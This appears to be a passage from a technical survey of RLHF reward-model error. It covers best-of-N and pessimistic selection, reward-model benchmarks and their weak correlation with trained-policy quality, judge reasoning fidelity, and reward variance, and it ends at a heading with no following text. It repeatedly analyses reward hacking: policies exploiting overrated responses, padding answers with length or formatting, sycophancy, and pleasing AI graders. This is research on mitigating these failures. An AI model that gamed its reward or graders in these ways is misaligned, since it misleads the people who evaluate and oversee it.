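The first term falls as N grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as those of $\pi^*$. The second rises because a larger sample is also more likely to contain something the reward model badly overrates. For a coefficient of 16 and an error of 0.01, the two terms are roughly:

| N | Shortage of good responses | Overrated responses | Total |
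|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 220 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best N is about 220. Huang and colleagues show that the rise after that is real by constructing problems in which the regret of best-of-N grows like $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$. They also prove that no algorithm with the same information can guarantee a regret below $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}$, which is 0.01 with these numbers. Any algorithm therefore needs good coverage to guarantee low regret, but there is a wide gap between this lower bound and what best-of-N guarantees.

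Their own algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, closes the gap up to a constant factor. It aims to multiply the reference probability of each response by

$$\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\hat R(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To do this, it draws N responses, estimates $\lambda$ from them, and then accepts or rejects responses at random in proportion to this weight. The weight rises in a straight line with the score, while under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. In the rare-response example with $\beta = 0.01$, the KL policy gives the bad response about 80% of the time and this policy gives it 0.12% of the time.

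Once N is large enough for the chosen $\beta$, drawing more responses doesn't weaken the guarantee. But the best $\beta$ is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}$, and an engineer usually knows neither $\varepsilon$ nor $C_{\pi^*}$.

The experiments are less decisive than the theory. Huang and colleagues compared the algorithm with best-of-8,192 on three sets of maths and science questions, using four reward models. Pessimism did better in 8 of the 12 combinations, often by less than the margin of error. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-8,192 with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward models, best-of-N was slightly ahead on the same problems. The comparison favours pessimism because it used the best $\beta$ for each combination but kept N fixed at a very large value.

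### A different goal gives a different answer

Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that expected true reward is often the wrong goal. Outside tasks with right and wrong answers, people rarely observe a numerical reward. They usually judge a model by its win rate, how often its response beats one from the reference policy, with ties counting half.

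They also object to squared error, because multiplying every score by ten changes the error but not the response that best-of-N picks. They instead measure how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two responses from the reference policy is better. If there are no ties, this equals 1 minus the ranking accuracy.

With these definitions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The loss of win rate has two parts, as before. One is proportional to N times the pairwise error. The other is roughly the part of $\pi^*$ that best-of-N can't reproduce, because best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely.

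The answers differ because win rate caps the value of an exceptional response. Compared with a response that beats 99% of the reference policy's responses, one that beats 99.99% raises the win rate by less than one percentage point, even if its true reward is ten times as high. The problems that make best-of-N look poor for expected reward depend on such rare responses, which hardly affect the win rate.

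A slightly worse answer and a dangerous one each count as one loss in a win rate. The result is therefore reassuring for someone who compares chat models by win rate, but much less so for someone who worries about rare, serious harm.

A large N still leads to reward hacking under either goal. As a simple fix, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N responses and picking one at random from the top $1/M$ of them by score. With $M = 10$, the bad response in the example has at most a 0.1% chance of being chosen, however large N is. An engineer still has to choose $M$, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual method.

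### Moving labels to where the policy goes

Finding the bad response in the example takes thousands of random samples, but the fully optimised policy gives it every time, so one human judgement of that policy's output would reveal the mistake. The usual way to exploit this is to train a policy, collect comparisons of its responses, retrain the reward model, and repeat. Every round needs new labels and another training run, and if the reward model has a thousand unrelated flaws, each round may reveal only one of them.

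Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reduce the effort these rounds take by starting from a handwritten proxy and learning only a correction to it. In each round they train a policy on the current reward and compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy. When the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, the training objective discourages any correction. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the objective favours lowering the reward of the rejected trajectory over raising that of the preferred one, on the assumption that most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high.

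They tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks, with preferences simulated from the true reward. After the first round of preferences, no rival method, including those that learned a reward from scratch, significantly outperformed it on any of the four tasks. On the glucose task, however, training longer on the repaired reward eventually lowered the true return.

One of their theorems guarantees that the trained policy is at least as good as the reference policy once another round no longer changes it. The guarantee has no coverage coefficient because it assumes error-free preferences between all trajectories the two policies can produce. In practice, people can compare only a sample of these trajectories, and some of their judgments are wrong.

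Even the optimised policy's outputs may be too narrow a set to label, because correcting one error can lead the next policy to produce different outputs. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling for choosing which outputs experts should label to correct an AI judge. The method starts from the policy trained on the current judge and gives extra weight to that policy's rarer outputs, so that the labels cover any outputs that a slightly different judge might rate highly.

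Their theory includes a case much like the rare-response example. Suppose there is one good output and 100 bad ones, the judge overrates all the bad ones, and each label corrects only the output it belongs to. If the original model gives a bad output 0.01% of the time, then with 95% probability, 700,000 labels on its samples will leave enough errors for strong optimisation to exploit. About 1,500 labels on envelope samples will correct every error with the same probability.

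The method assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues admit that one typically can't verify this. The method still reduced reward hacking in their experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Correcting the judge with samples from the original model, instead of from the envelope, did not fix the problem.

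### Reweighting old labels

A cheaper idea is to keep the existing comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble the current policy's responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply the training loss on each pair by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

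With unlimited data, this reweighting produces the reward model that best fits human preferences between the current policy's responses. Reweighting matters when no model of the chosen size can fit every response well, because the reweighted model makes its errors on responses the policy no longer produces.

Large weights are a problem when data is limited. If both responses in a pair have become ten times as likely, the pair gets a weight of 100. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the error that grows in proportion to the largest weight, so a largest weight of 100 requires about 10,000 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. In their language-model experiments, they therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 100 into 1.005 and a weight of 100 million into 1.02.

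Their method did improve results on a summarisation task, where a larger reward model stood in for the ground truth. Ordinary RLHF won 62.9% of comparisons with the reference summaries. Training in two stages, with a reweighted reward model for the second, raised this to 71.4%, and a third stage raised it to 73.6%.

It is less clear that the reweighting was responsible. The method also updates the KL penalty at each stage to keep the policy close to its latest version instead of the original one. In a separate single-run comparison, ordinary RLHF scored 59.6%, updating the penalty without reweighting scored 67.5%, and the full two-stage method scored 68.6%. One would expect reweighting to have a small effect with weights so close to 1.

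Reweighting also can't supply missing information, and a dataset of 1,000 comparisons has an 82% chance of not containing the bad response. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about choosing which items in a fixed pool to label: if the optimal policy uses a feature that the pool doesn't cover, no choice of labels can recover its value.

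### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Pessimism can also be applied to each response separately. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts badly on unfamiliar responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of its prediction error from each response's reward score and picks the response with the highest result.

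They tested it with a small Llama model and best-of-512 on three sets of problems. The small network was trained only on GSM8K, so its training included neither the harder maths problems of MATH-500 nor the varied reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method of choosing the response | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
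| Penalty for unfamiliarity alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| Both combined | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

The combination beat the reward model alone on every set. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked even better, and even on GSM8K the reward score added less than one percentage point. In these experiments, much of the benefit came from choosing typical responses.

One example from Yu and colleagues suggests why. The response that the reward model ranked first was a long, wrong solution that didn't follow the required answer format, and the penalty lowered it to 996th out of 1,000. Following the format is a useful sign of a good response on these tasks, but unusual responses aren't always bad, and the penalty would also lower the score of an original proof. Nor is the penalty a proven bound on the reward model's error, since the supporting theorem covers only a simplified linear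 setting.

### Which coefficients an engineer can estimate

Best-of-N is the easiest case. For continuous scores, the earlier formula for its chi-squared divergence gives a coefficient slightly above N/2 for any prompt and reward model.

An engineer can estimate $C_\pi$ for a policy trained by RLHF by sampling its responses, dividing each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference policy, and averaging the ratios. But a few rare responses can dominate the average. If a policy gives the bad response 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, the coefficient is about 2, and half of that comes from the bad response. A sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of missing the bad response and giving an estimate of about 1.

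The KL divergence is easier to estimate than $C_\pi$, which is always at least $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. At a KL divergence of 10, the coefficient is at least 22,000, so the root mean squared error would have to be below 0.007, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the bound to guarantee anything.

The coefficient of the best policy is harder to find because nobody knows that policy. If answers are either right or wrong, the coefficient is 1 divided by the share of the reference policy's answers that are right, so it is 5 if the reference policy is right 20% of the time. For open-ended tasks, theorists often assume that the coefficient is finite, as *Policy as Data* (2026) does explicitly in its analysis of learning from stored experience.

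Coverage can also get worse during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case in which the starting policy is twice as likely to give a second-best response as the best one. Training at first shifts probability towards the second-best response. Expected reward rises throughout this phase, but coverage of the best response becomes exponentially worse. Measuring the coefficient only at the start would miss this decline.

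That leaves the reward model's error. As Tang and colleagues point out, researchers usually can't calculate the squared error from comparisons, because comparisons don't include the true rewards. Ranking errors are easier to count, but a test set can't rule out rare ones. Even if experts check 1,000 random responses and find that the reward model scores them all correctly, they can be 95% confident only that the model gets fewer than 0.3% of responses wrong. If it scored 0.3% of responses wrongly, and highly enough to come first, best-of-16 would return one of them 5% of the time, and best-of-1,000 would do so 95% of the time.

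## Do benchmark scores predict the trained model's quality?

Few engineers can estimate a coverage coefficient, so they usually choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items for comparing reward models. The score is useful if higher-scoring reward models produce better policies. Whether they do depends heavily on how the engineer uses the reward model.

### What a benchmark contains

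Each item in a reward model benchmark has a prompt, at least one good and one bad response, and labels that record which is which. The reward model scores every response, and its ranking accuracy is the share of items on which the good response scores highest.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains: factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished messages from people to chatbots. Language models wrote most of the responses, and the source of the labels differs by domain. For factual questions, two AI judges had to agree on which responses were accurate. For instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checks the response. For maths, the researchers used the most common answer among several models' attempts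 as the key, then checked every item by hand.

Most items have one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing gets 25% of them right. A reward model that scores the good response above each bad one 90% of the time, independently, gets the whole item right only 73% of the time. The best reward model in the paper scored 84% overall and 66% on precise instructions.

The bad responses in the benchmarks are typical failures of ordinary language models. A policy trained for a long time against a particular reward model may fail in quite different ways, so a benchmark score, like any other test error, may not cover the responses that the policy produces.

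### Testing a benchmark against human votes

Researchers test whether a benchmark is predictive by scoring many reward models on it, using each one to train a policy or select responses, and correlating the benchmark scores with the quality of the results. Each reward model supplies one data point, and obtaining it can require a full training run.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built the first benchmark directly linked to human judgements of the trained models. Their Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) have two parts. One contains 16,038 comparisons that visitors to Chatbot Arena made between answers from 20 language models. The other has 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check, with 32 responses to each prompt from the same language model. Frick and colleagues used these responses to plot how often the one a reward model scores highest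 is correct as the number of candidates rises from 1 to 32. On programming problems, many reward models chose worse responses as the number of candidates grew.

Frick and colleagues also trained a language model with each of several reward models and put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena for people to vote on. Among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the votes. Developers may have tuned their reward models to that benchmark, a possibility that Malik and colleagues also raise.

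The PPE test was less demanding of reward models than ordinary RLHF. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the test used direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on a fixed set of ranked responses. The policy doesn't keep generating new responses for the reward model to score, so training has less opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### Best-of-N and PPO give different answers

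The largest test so far used 113 reward models. Malik and colleagues used an open language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven existing test sets. Each reward model then scored the responses, and the highest-scoring one was selected. Across the reward models, the average quality of the selected responses had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score, so the score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in quality.

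The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many answers right that the reward models had little to choose between. The correlation may therefore be lower for stronger models, which are the ones people most want to improve.

Malik and colleagues then trained the same language model with 17 reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

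Nine of the reward models had benchmark scores between 50 and 69, came from the same line of models as the policy, and were trained on prompts like those in the PPO run. The policies trained with them averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. Three reward models made deliberately bad by flipping labels in their training data produced policies that averaged 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0.

Each of the other five reward models was mismatched with either the policy or its prompts. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different fine-tuned version of the same base model. They had the three highest benchmark scores of the 17 and the three best results with best-of-16, but their PPO policies averaged only 54.5 to 56.4. The other two had the same lineage as the policy but had trained on different prompts, and their policies averaged 57.0 and 58.5.

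The published scores of these 17 reward models give very different correlations depending on which ones the calculation includes:

| Reward models included | Correlation of benchmark score with best-of-16 result | Correlation of benchmark score with PPO result |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| All but the single worst | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| All but the three bad ones | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| The nine good ones that match the policy | 0.71 | −0.26 |

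With PPO, the benchmark could detect a broken reward model but couldn't distinguish between good ones. The reward models with the highest scores happened to be the ones that didn't match the policy, so the −0.72 doesn't mean that a high score does harm.

With best-of-16, an engineer who picks the reward model with the highest benchmark score of the 17 gets the best result. With PPO, the same choice improves the policy by 0.4 points, when another reward model would have improved it by 6.6. If the engineer first rules out the mismatched reward models, the highest scorer falls only 0.9 points short of the best choice. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model, instead of downloading the reward model.

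The advice is plausible, although the finding about lineage rests on three reward models that started from the same model. Malik and colleagues repeated those three runs with a weaker KL penalty and saw the same gap. They also found that reward models tend to rate responses from their own base model more highly than other reward models do, but didn't establish that this causes the poor PPO results. Their PPO scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show any decline later in training.

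A different benchmark wouldn't have solved the problem, because the 17 reward models' scores on the original RewardBench, both parts of PPE and RM-Bench all correlated with their RewardBench 2 scores at 0.89 to 0.97.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), another group found an even weaker link. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. Ranking accuracy poorly predicted how much each language model improved. Even variants that don't count harmless mistakes had correlations with improvement below 0.4, some of them negative.

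### Two judges with the same score

The R-Align paper studies reward models that read two responses, explain in writing which is better, and then give a verdict instead of a numerical score. Lai and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model, with RRM-32B, which its developers had trained specifically to judge. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last two columns include only items with a correct verdict.

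| Test set | Correct verdicts: Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts: RRM-32B | Wrong reasons: Qwen3-14B | Wrong reasons: RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2, split into pairs | 87.9 | 88.5 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| PPE human preferences | 65.2 | 65.1 | 36.9 | 62.4 |

Judging by their verdicts alone, neither Qwen3-14B nor RRM-32B was the better judge. Lai and colleagues then used each one to train Qwen3-8B with PPO, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score over eight tests rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B.

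The last two columns of the table suggest why. In an example from the paper, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. One response is sympathetic, and the other is a clinical lecture on anxiety. A judge that prefers the sympathetic response because it has bullet points picks the right response, but for the wrong reason. During training, a policy can earn reward from that judge by adding bullet points without being sympathetic.

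To check the judge's reasons, Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro, a Google language model, write a reference explanation for every item. It summarised human reviewers' comments where they existed and otherwise worked backwards from the label. It then checked whether the judge's explanation identified the same decisive difference. The fidelity score is the share of all items on which the judge's verdict and reasons are both right. On HelpSteer3 it was 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B.

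Across the judges that Lai and colleagues used for training, the fidelity score on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.947 with the average performance of the trained policy, compared with 0.366 for ordinary accuracy. However, there seem to have been only seven judges, and one of them, RRM-32B, accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity also stays ahead of accuracy on the other two test sets, so measuring it probably does add something, but much less than the first two correlations suggest.

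An experiment in the same paper gives better evidence because it changes the judge's training directly. Lai and colleagues trained two judges from each starting model on the same comparisons, rewarding one for any correct verdict and the other only for correct verdicts with correct reasons. Policies trained with the second kind of judge scored higher on average, at 59.7 compared with 57.6 for the smaller model and 61.7 compared with 59.4 for the larger. Part of the gain may come from the reference explanations, which gave the second kind of judge extra information from a stronger model.

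One comparison goes against the theory. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone lowered its fidelity score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the policy trained with this version did slightly better than the one trained with the original.

### Benchmarks for narrower questions

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang et al., 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark that tests a reward model's internal features instead of its rankings. It freezes the reward model and trains a small classifier on those features to predict labels for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If the classifier does well, the features contain the relevant information. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, used each one in PPO, and found a correlation above 0.8 between classifier accuracy and the policy's win rate on all six dimensions.

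The ten reward models came from two base models, each trained on five different amounts of data. More data should improve both the features and the policy, so almost any sensible measure would have done well in this test. The number of training comparisons alone might have predicted the win rates too. The result doesn't show whether MRMBench can identify the better of several reward models trained on similar amounts of data, which is the choice engineers usually face.

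*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 items has two good responses, only one of which meets the user's personal criteria. The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%.

Ma and colleagues used six reward models for best-of-16 and PPO, then compared their benchmark's ranking of the reward models with the ranking by results. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. They conclude that their benchmark is a faithful predictor because two rival benchmarks did worse, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.14. But a random ranking of six reward models would reach a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time.

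The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy, which was close to chance, came second of the six in both downstream tests. Two of the six made the policy worse under PPO, which ran without a KL penalty. Without the near-chance model, the rank correlation for PPO rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Because one reward model changes the result that much, we can't tell from these six whether the benchmark works.

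The evidence is somewhat stronger for CARB, a benchmark of cultural awareness. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and tested them on cultural questions in several languages. CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the results, while scores on M-RewardBench, a machine translation of the original RewardBench, accounted for less than 10%. A benchmark seems to predict policy quality better when its items resemble the policy's intended task.

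### How many reward models are behind each correlation

Six reward models can be ranked in 720 ways, and quite a few of those rankings resemble any given ranking by chance, so a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The threshold for an ordinary correlation is 0.75 with seven reward models, 0.63 with ten, 0.48 with 17 and 0.18 with 113.

The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for the main results. Where a paper reports only that a correlation exceeds some value, the interval is for that value.

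| Measure and use | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| CARB, reinforcement learning | 17 | Above 0.77 | 0.47 to 0.92 |
| MRMBench, PPO | 10 | Above 0.8 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| R-Align fidelity on HelpSteer3, PPO | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| R-Align accuracy on HelpSteer3, PPO | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Personalized RewardBench, PPO | 6 | 0.37 (ranks) | −0.6 to 0.9 |

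Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula assumes that the reward models are independent draws from one population. Reward models that share a base model or training data, like the ten used in MRMBench, provide less information than the same number of independent models would.

Adding test items makes each reward model's score more precise, but it doesn't show whether other reward models would follow the same pattern. Ma and colleagues report each reward model's accuracy to within about three percentage points and argue that their rankings are therefore robust, but that margin only describes the precision of the scores for the six reward models they tested.

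Trying many metrics also makes it more likely that some will appear predictive by chance. Frick and colleagues compute 12 metrics across 12 domains and look for those that best predict the votes. If all 144 combinations were available and none predicted the votes, about seven would still be statistically significant at the 5% level. The best metric from such a search needs a second test on new reward models.

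Pooling can also inflate a correlation. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for learned simulators of physical environments, reports a correlation of 0.92 between the success rates of policies trained with two kinds of reward, but cautions that some of this may come from mixing easy and hard tasks and from including the same baselines in both sets of results. Correlations for text reward models can be inflated in a similar way when a sample mixes broken models with good ones, as the RewardBench 2 figures for PPO show.

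Noise, by contrast, lowers the measured correlation. If half of the variation in the measured quality of policies comes from chance in training, a true correlation of 0.9 will appear as about 0.64. A weak correlation based on one training run per reward model is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark is useless. Training several policies with each reward model would reduce this noise but multiply the compute required.

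### What takes the place of true reward

All of the language-model experiments use a stand-in for true reward, and the correlation can be misleading if the stand-in makes the same mistakes as the reward model.

Suppose that a reward model and an AI judge both add one point for every 100 extra words. Training makes the policy's responses 300 words longer and lowers their real quality by two points. The judge's score still rises by one point, because the extra length adds three. A benchmark whose labels also favour long responses would then seem to predict success, when it has predicted the effect of a length bias that it shares with the reward model and the judge.

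Human votes are the closest proxy for what people want, but PPE takes both its preference labels and its final results from Chatbot Arena. If its voters prefer confident answers whether or not they are right, the benchmark, the reward model and the final vote can all favor the wrong response. Voters also see only a policy's ordinary answers, so they are unlikely to see a rare, serious failure.

AI judges are cheaper but more directly linked to many reward models. One of the main datasets that Malik and colleagues used to train theirs contains 270,000 comparisons made by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. If GPT-4o also judged the policies trained with those reward models, its ratings would favor its own biases. The CARB experiments had a similar overlap, since GPT-4o checked the benchmark's items and rated the policies' open-ended answers. In R-Align, Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations and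 decided which judges agreed with them. When Gemini-3-Pro was itself tested, it had the lowest rate of wrong reasons of any model on all three test sets.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* uses a larger reward model as the stand-in. This has the same weakness if both reward models learned from similar comparisons, but it lets researchers score every response cheaply and plot the whole course of training.

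Automatic checks are less likely to share a reward model's biases. A program that compares a maths answer with the key isn't affected by length or tone. But it can't assess kindness or good advice, and it passes a right answer that came from bad reasoning. Simulated robot tasks avoid most of these difficulties because the simulator defines success. In such tasks, *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy on held-out trajectories and the performance of the trained policy. This suggests that the weak results for text don't apply to all reward models.

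A study's conclusion can depend on which tests stand in for the trained model's quality. The best policy in the R-Align paper gained 7.8 points on average over the untrained model. It did slightly worse than the untrained model on all five automatically scored tests, which covered maths, science, coding and precise instructions. The entire gain came from three tests of conversation and general tasks in which an AI model grades the answers. The policy may have become better at conversation, which the judges were meant to train it for. It may also have learned to write answers that AI graders score highly, and we can't tell the two apart from the average score.

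Checking an AI judge against human raters is useful if the check uses responses like those the judge will score. Ma and colleagues found that their AI judge agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. In those pairs, one response was written to meet the user's criteria and the other to avoid them, so the difference was obvious. In the experiment, the judge scored the output of policies trained against a reward model, where subtle or unfamiliar failures are more likely. A more relevant check would have people rate a sample of that output, especially the highest-scoring responses.

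## Why the same reward error can hurt, do nothing or help

Even if researchers could measure true reward directly, ranking accuracy would not capture everything that determines the result of training. The regret between optimal policies depends only on where training would end if it ran forever. A real run starts from a particular policy, changes it in small steps and stops early, so its regret also depends on the path it takes. Two reward models with the same optimal policy can therefore produce very different policies by the time training stops.

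### When the scores are too close together

A policy learns from differences between the scores of its own responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure these differences by reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the responses that the policy gives to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat R(x,y)\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(\hat R(x,y)-\hat R(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

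If a policy gives each of two responses half the time, scores of 1 and 0 have a variance of 0.25, and scores of 0.55 and 0.45 have a variance of 0.0025. Both sets of scores rank the pair correctly.

The usual RLHF algorithms are policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. In the simplest case, with one parameter per response and no KL penalty, the proxy return rises at a rate of $\sum_y \pi(y)^2(\hat R(y)-J_{\hat R}(\pi))^2$. The variance is the same sum with $\pi(y)$ in place of $\pi(y)^2$, so the rate can't exceed the variance. When the variance is low, small changes to the policy barely change the proxy return.

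Razin and colleagues prove a similar limit for language models in general, assuming exact gradients and very small steps. Raising the expected value of any reward, including the true one, by a fixed amount takes at least $c\,v^{-1/3}$ time, where $v$ is the average reward variance at the start of training and $c$ is a constant. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The constant depends on the response length and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters, and the bound weakens if that sensitivity grows during training.

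A second theorem concerns policies with one parameter per response. It shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the true return rise arbitrarily slowly, while some almost completely inaccurate one makes it rise quickly. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above the rest and ranks the others in reverse order of their true reward. With 1,000 possible responses, it orders at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. The theorem proves that such reward models exist but doesn't establish how common they are in practice.

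To test the idea, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true reward. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts for which the responses came from the policy. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table gives each model's properties after the researchers put all the models on the same scale.

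| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

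They then trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with each reward model. True reward rose much more slowly with the sixth than with less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on a learned reward model beat training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, gains from the learned reward models levelled off sooner, and true reward could fall.

Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. But variance and accuracy on the policy's responses correlated at 0.999 among the five trained reward models, so we can't tell from those five which of the two mattered. The evidence for variance comes mainly from the sixth model, which differs from ArmoRM only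 in the size of the gaps between its rewards.

High variance isn't enough to raise true reward either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and those gains didn't carry over to true reward. Which of the four worked best also depended on the policy. A reward model that singles out one good response gives a clear signal to a policy that sometimes produces that response, but almost none to a policy that hardly ever does.

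In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of multiplying all the scores by a constant and saw the same trends. They point out that a real run estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses, so larger scores also amplify the noise in that estimate.

Best-of-N avoids this problem because it simply selects the response with the highest score. If a reward model ranks every response correctly, best-of-N returns the best of its N samples, however small the gaps between scores are. This is one plausible reason why benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-16 results so much better than PPO results.

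### How training moves probability

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* follows the probability of each response during training. Suppose that each response $y$ has its own parameter $\theta_y$ and a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. Policy gradient then changes the parameters according to

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(\hat R(y) - J_{\hat R}(\pi)\big).$$

The bracket is the response's score minus the policy's current average score. A response's parameter rises if the response scores above that average, and it rises faster if the policy already gives that response often. The parameter of a common, mediocre response can therefore rise faster than that of a rare, excellent one.

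In the paper's example, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1. The starting policy gives the best response 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and each bad one 15%, so its average reward is 0. The mediocre response's parameter rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the best response's at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so the best response loses probability at first.

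Suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average score drops to −0.9, and only the best response scores above it. Solving the equation for both rewards gives the following results, where one unit of time is ten steps at the paper's learning rate.

| Time | Trained on true reward: chance of best response | Trained on true reward: true return | Trained on wrong proxy: chance of best response | Trained on wrong proxy: true return |
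|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.00 | 5% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.60 | 12% | −0.02 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.70 | 59% | 0.45 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.76 | 95% | 0.93 |

With the wrong proxy, the policy gives the best response 90% of the time after about 15 units of time. With the true reward, reaching 90% takes on the order of 10,000 units, because training stalls at the mediocre response and the chance of the best response falls to roughly 0.02% before it recovers. Until about time 12, however, the policy trained on the true reward has the higher true return.

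Picking the reward with the higher initial variance would have been a mistake here, since the variance starts at 0.82 under the true reward and 0.19 under the wrong proxy. Training stalls because the variance collapses later, when the policy almost always gives the mediocre response.

The paper proves that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. With these rewards, the theorem covers only policies that initially give bad responses 4% to 8% of the time, but the policy in the example starts at 45% and still stalls.

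### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

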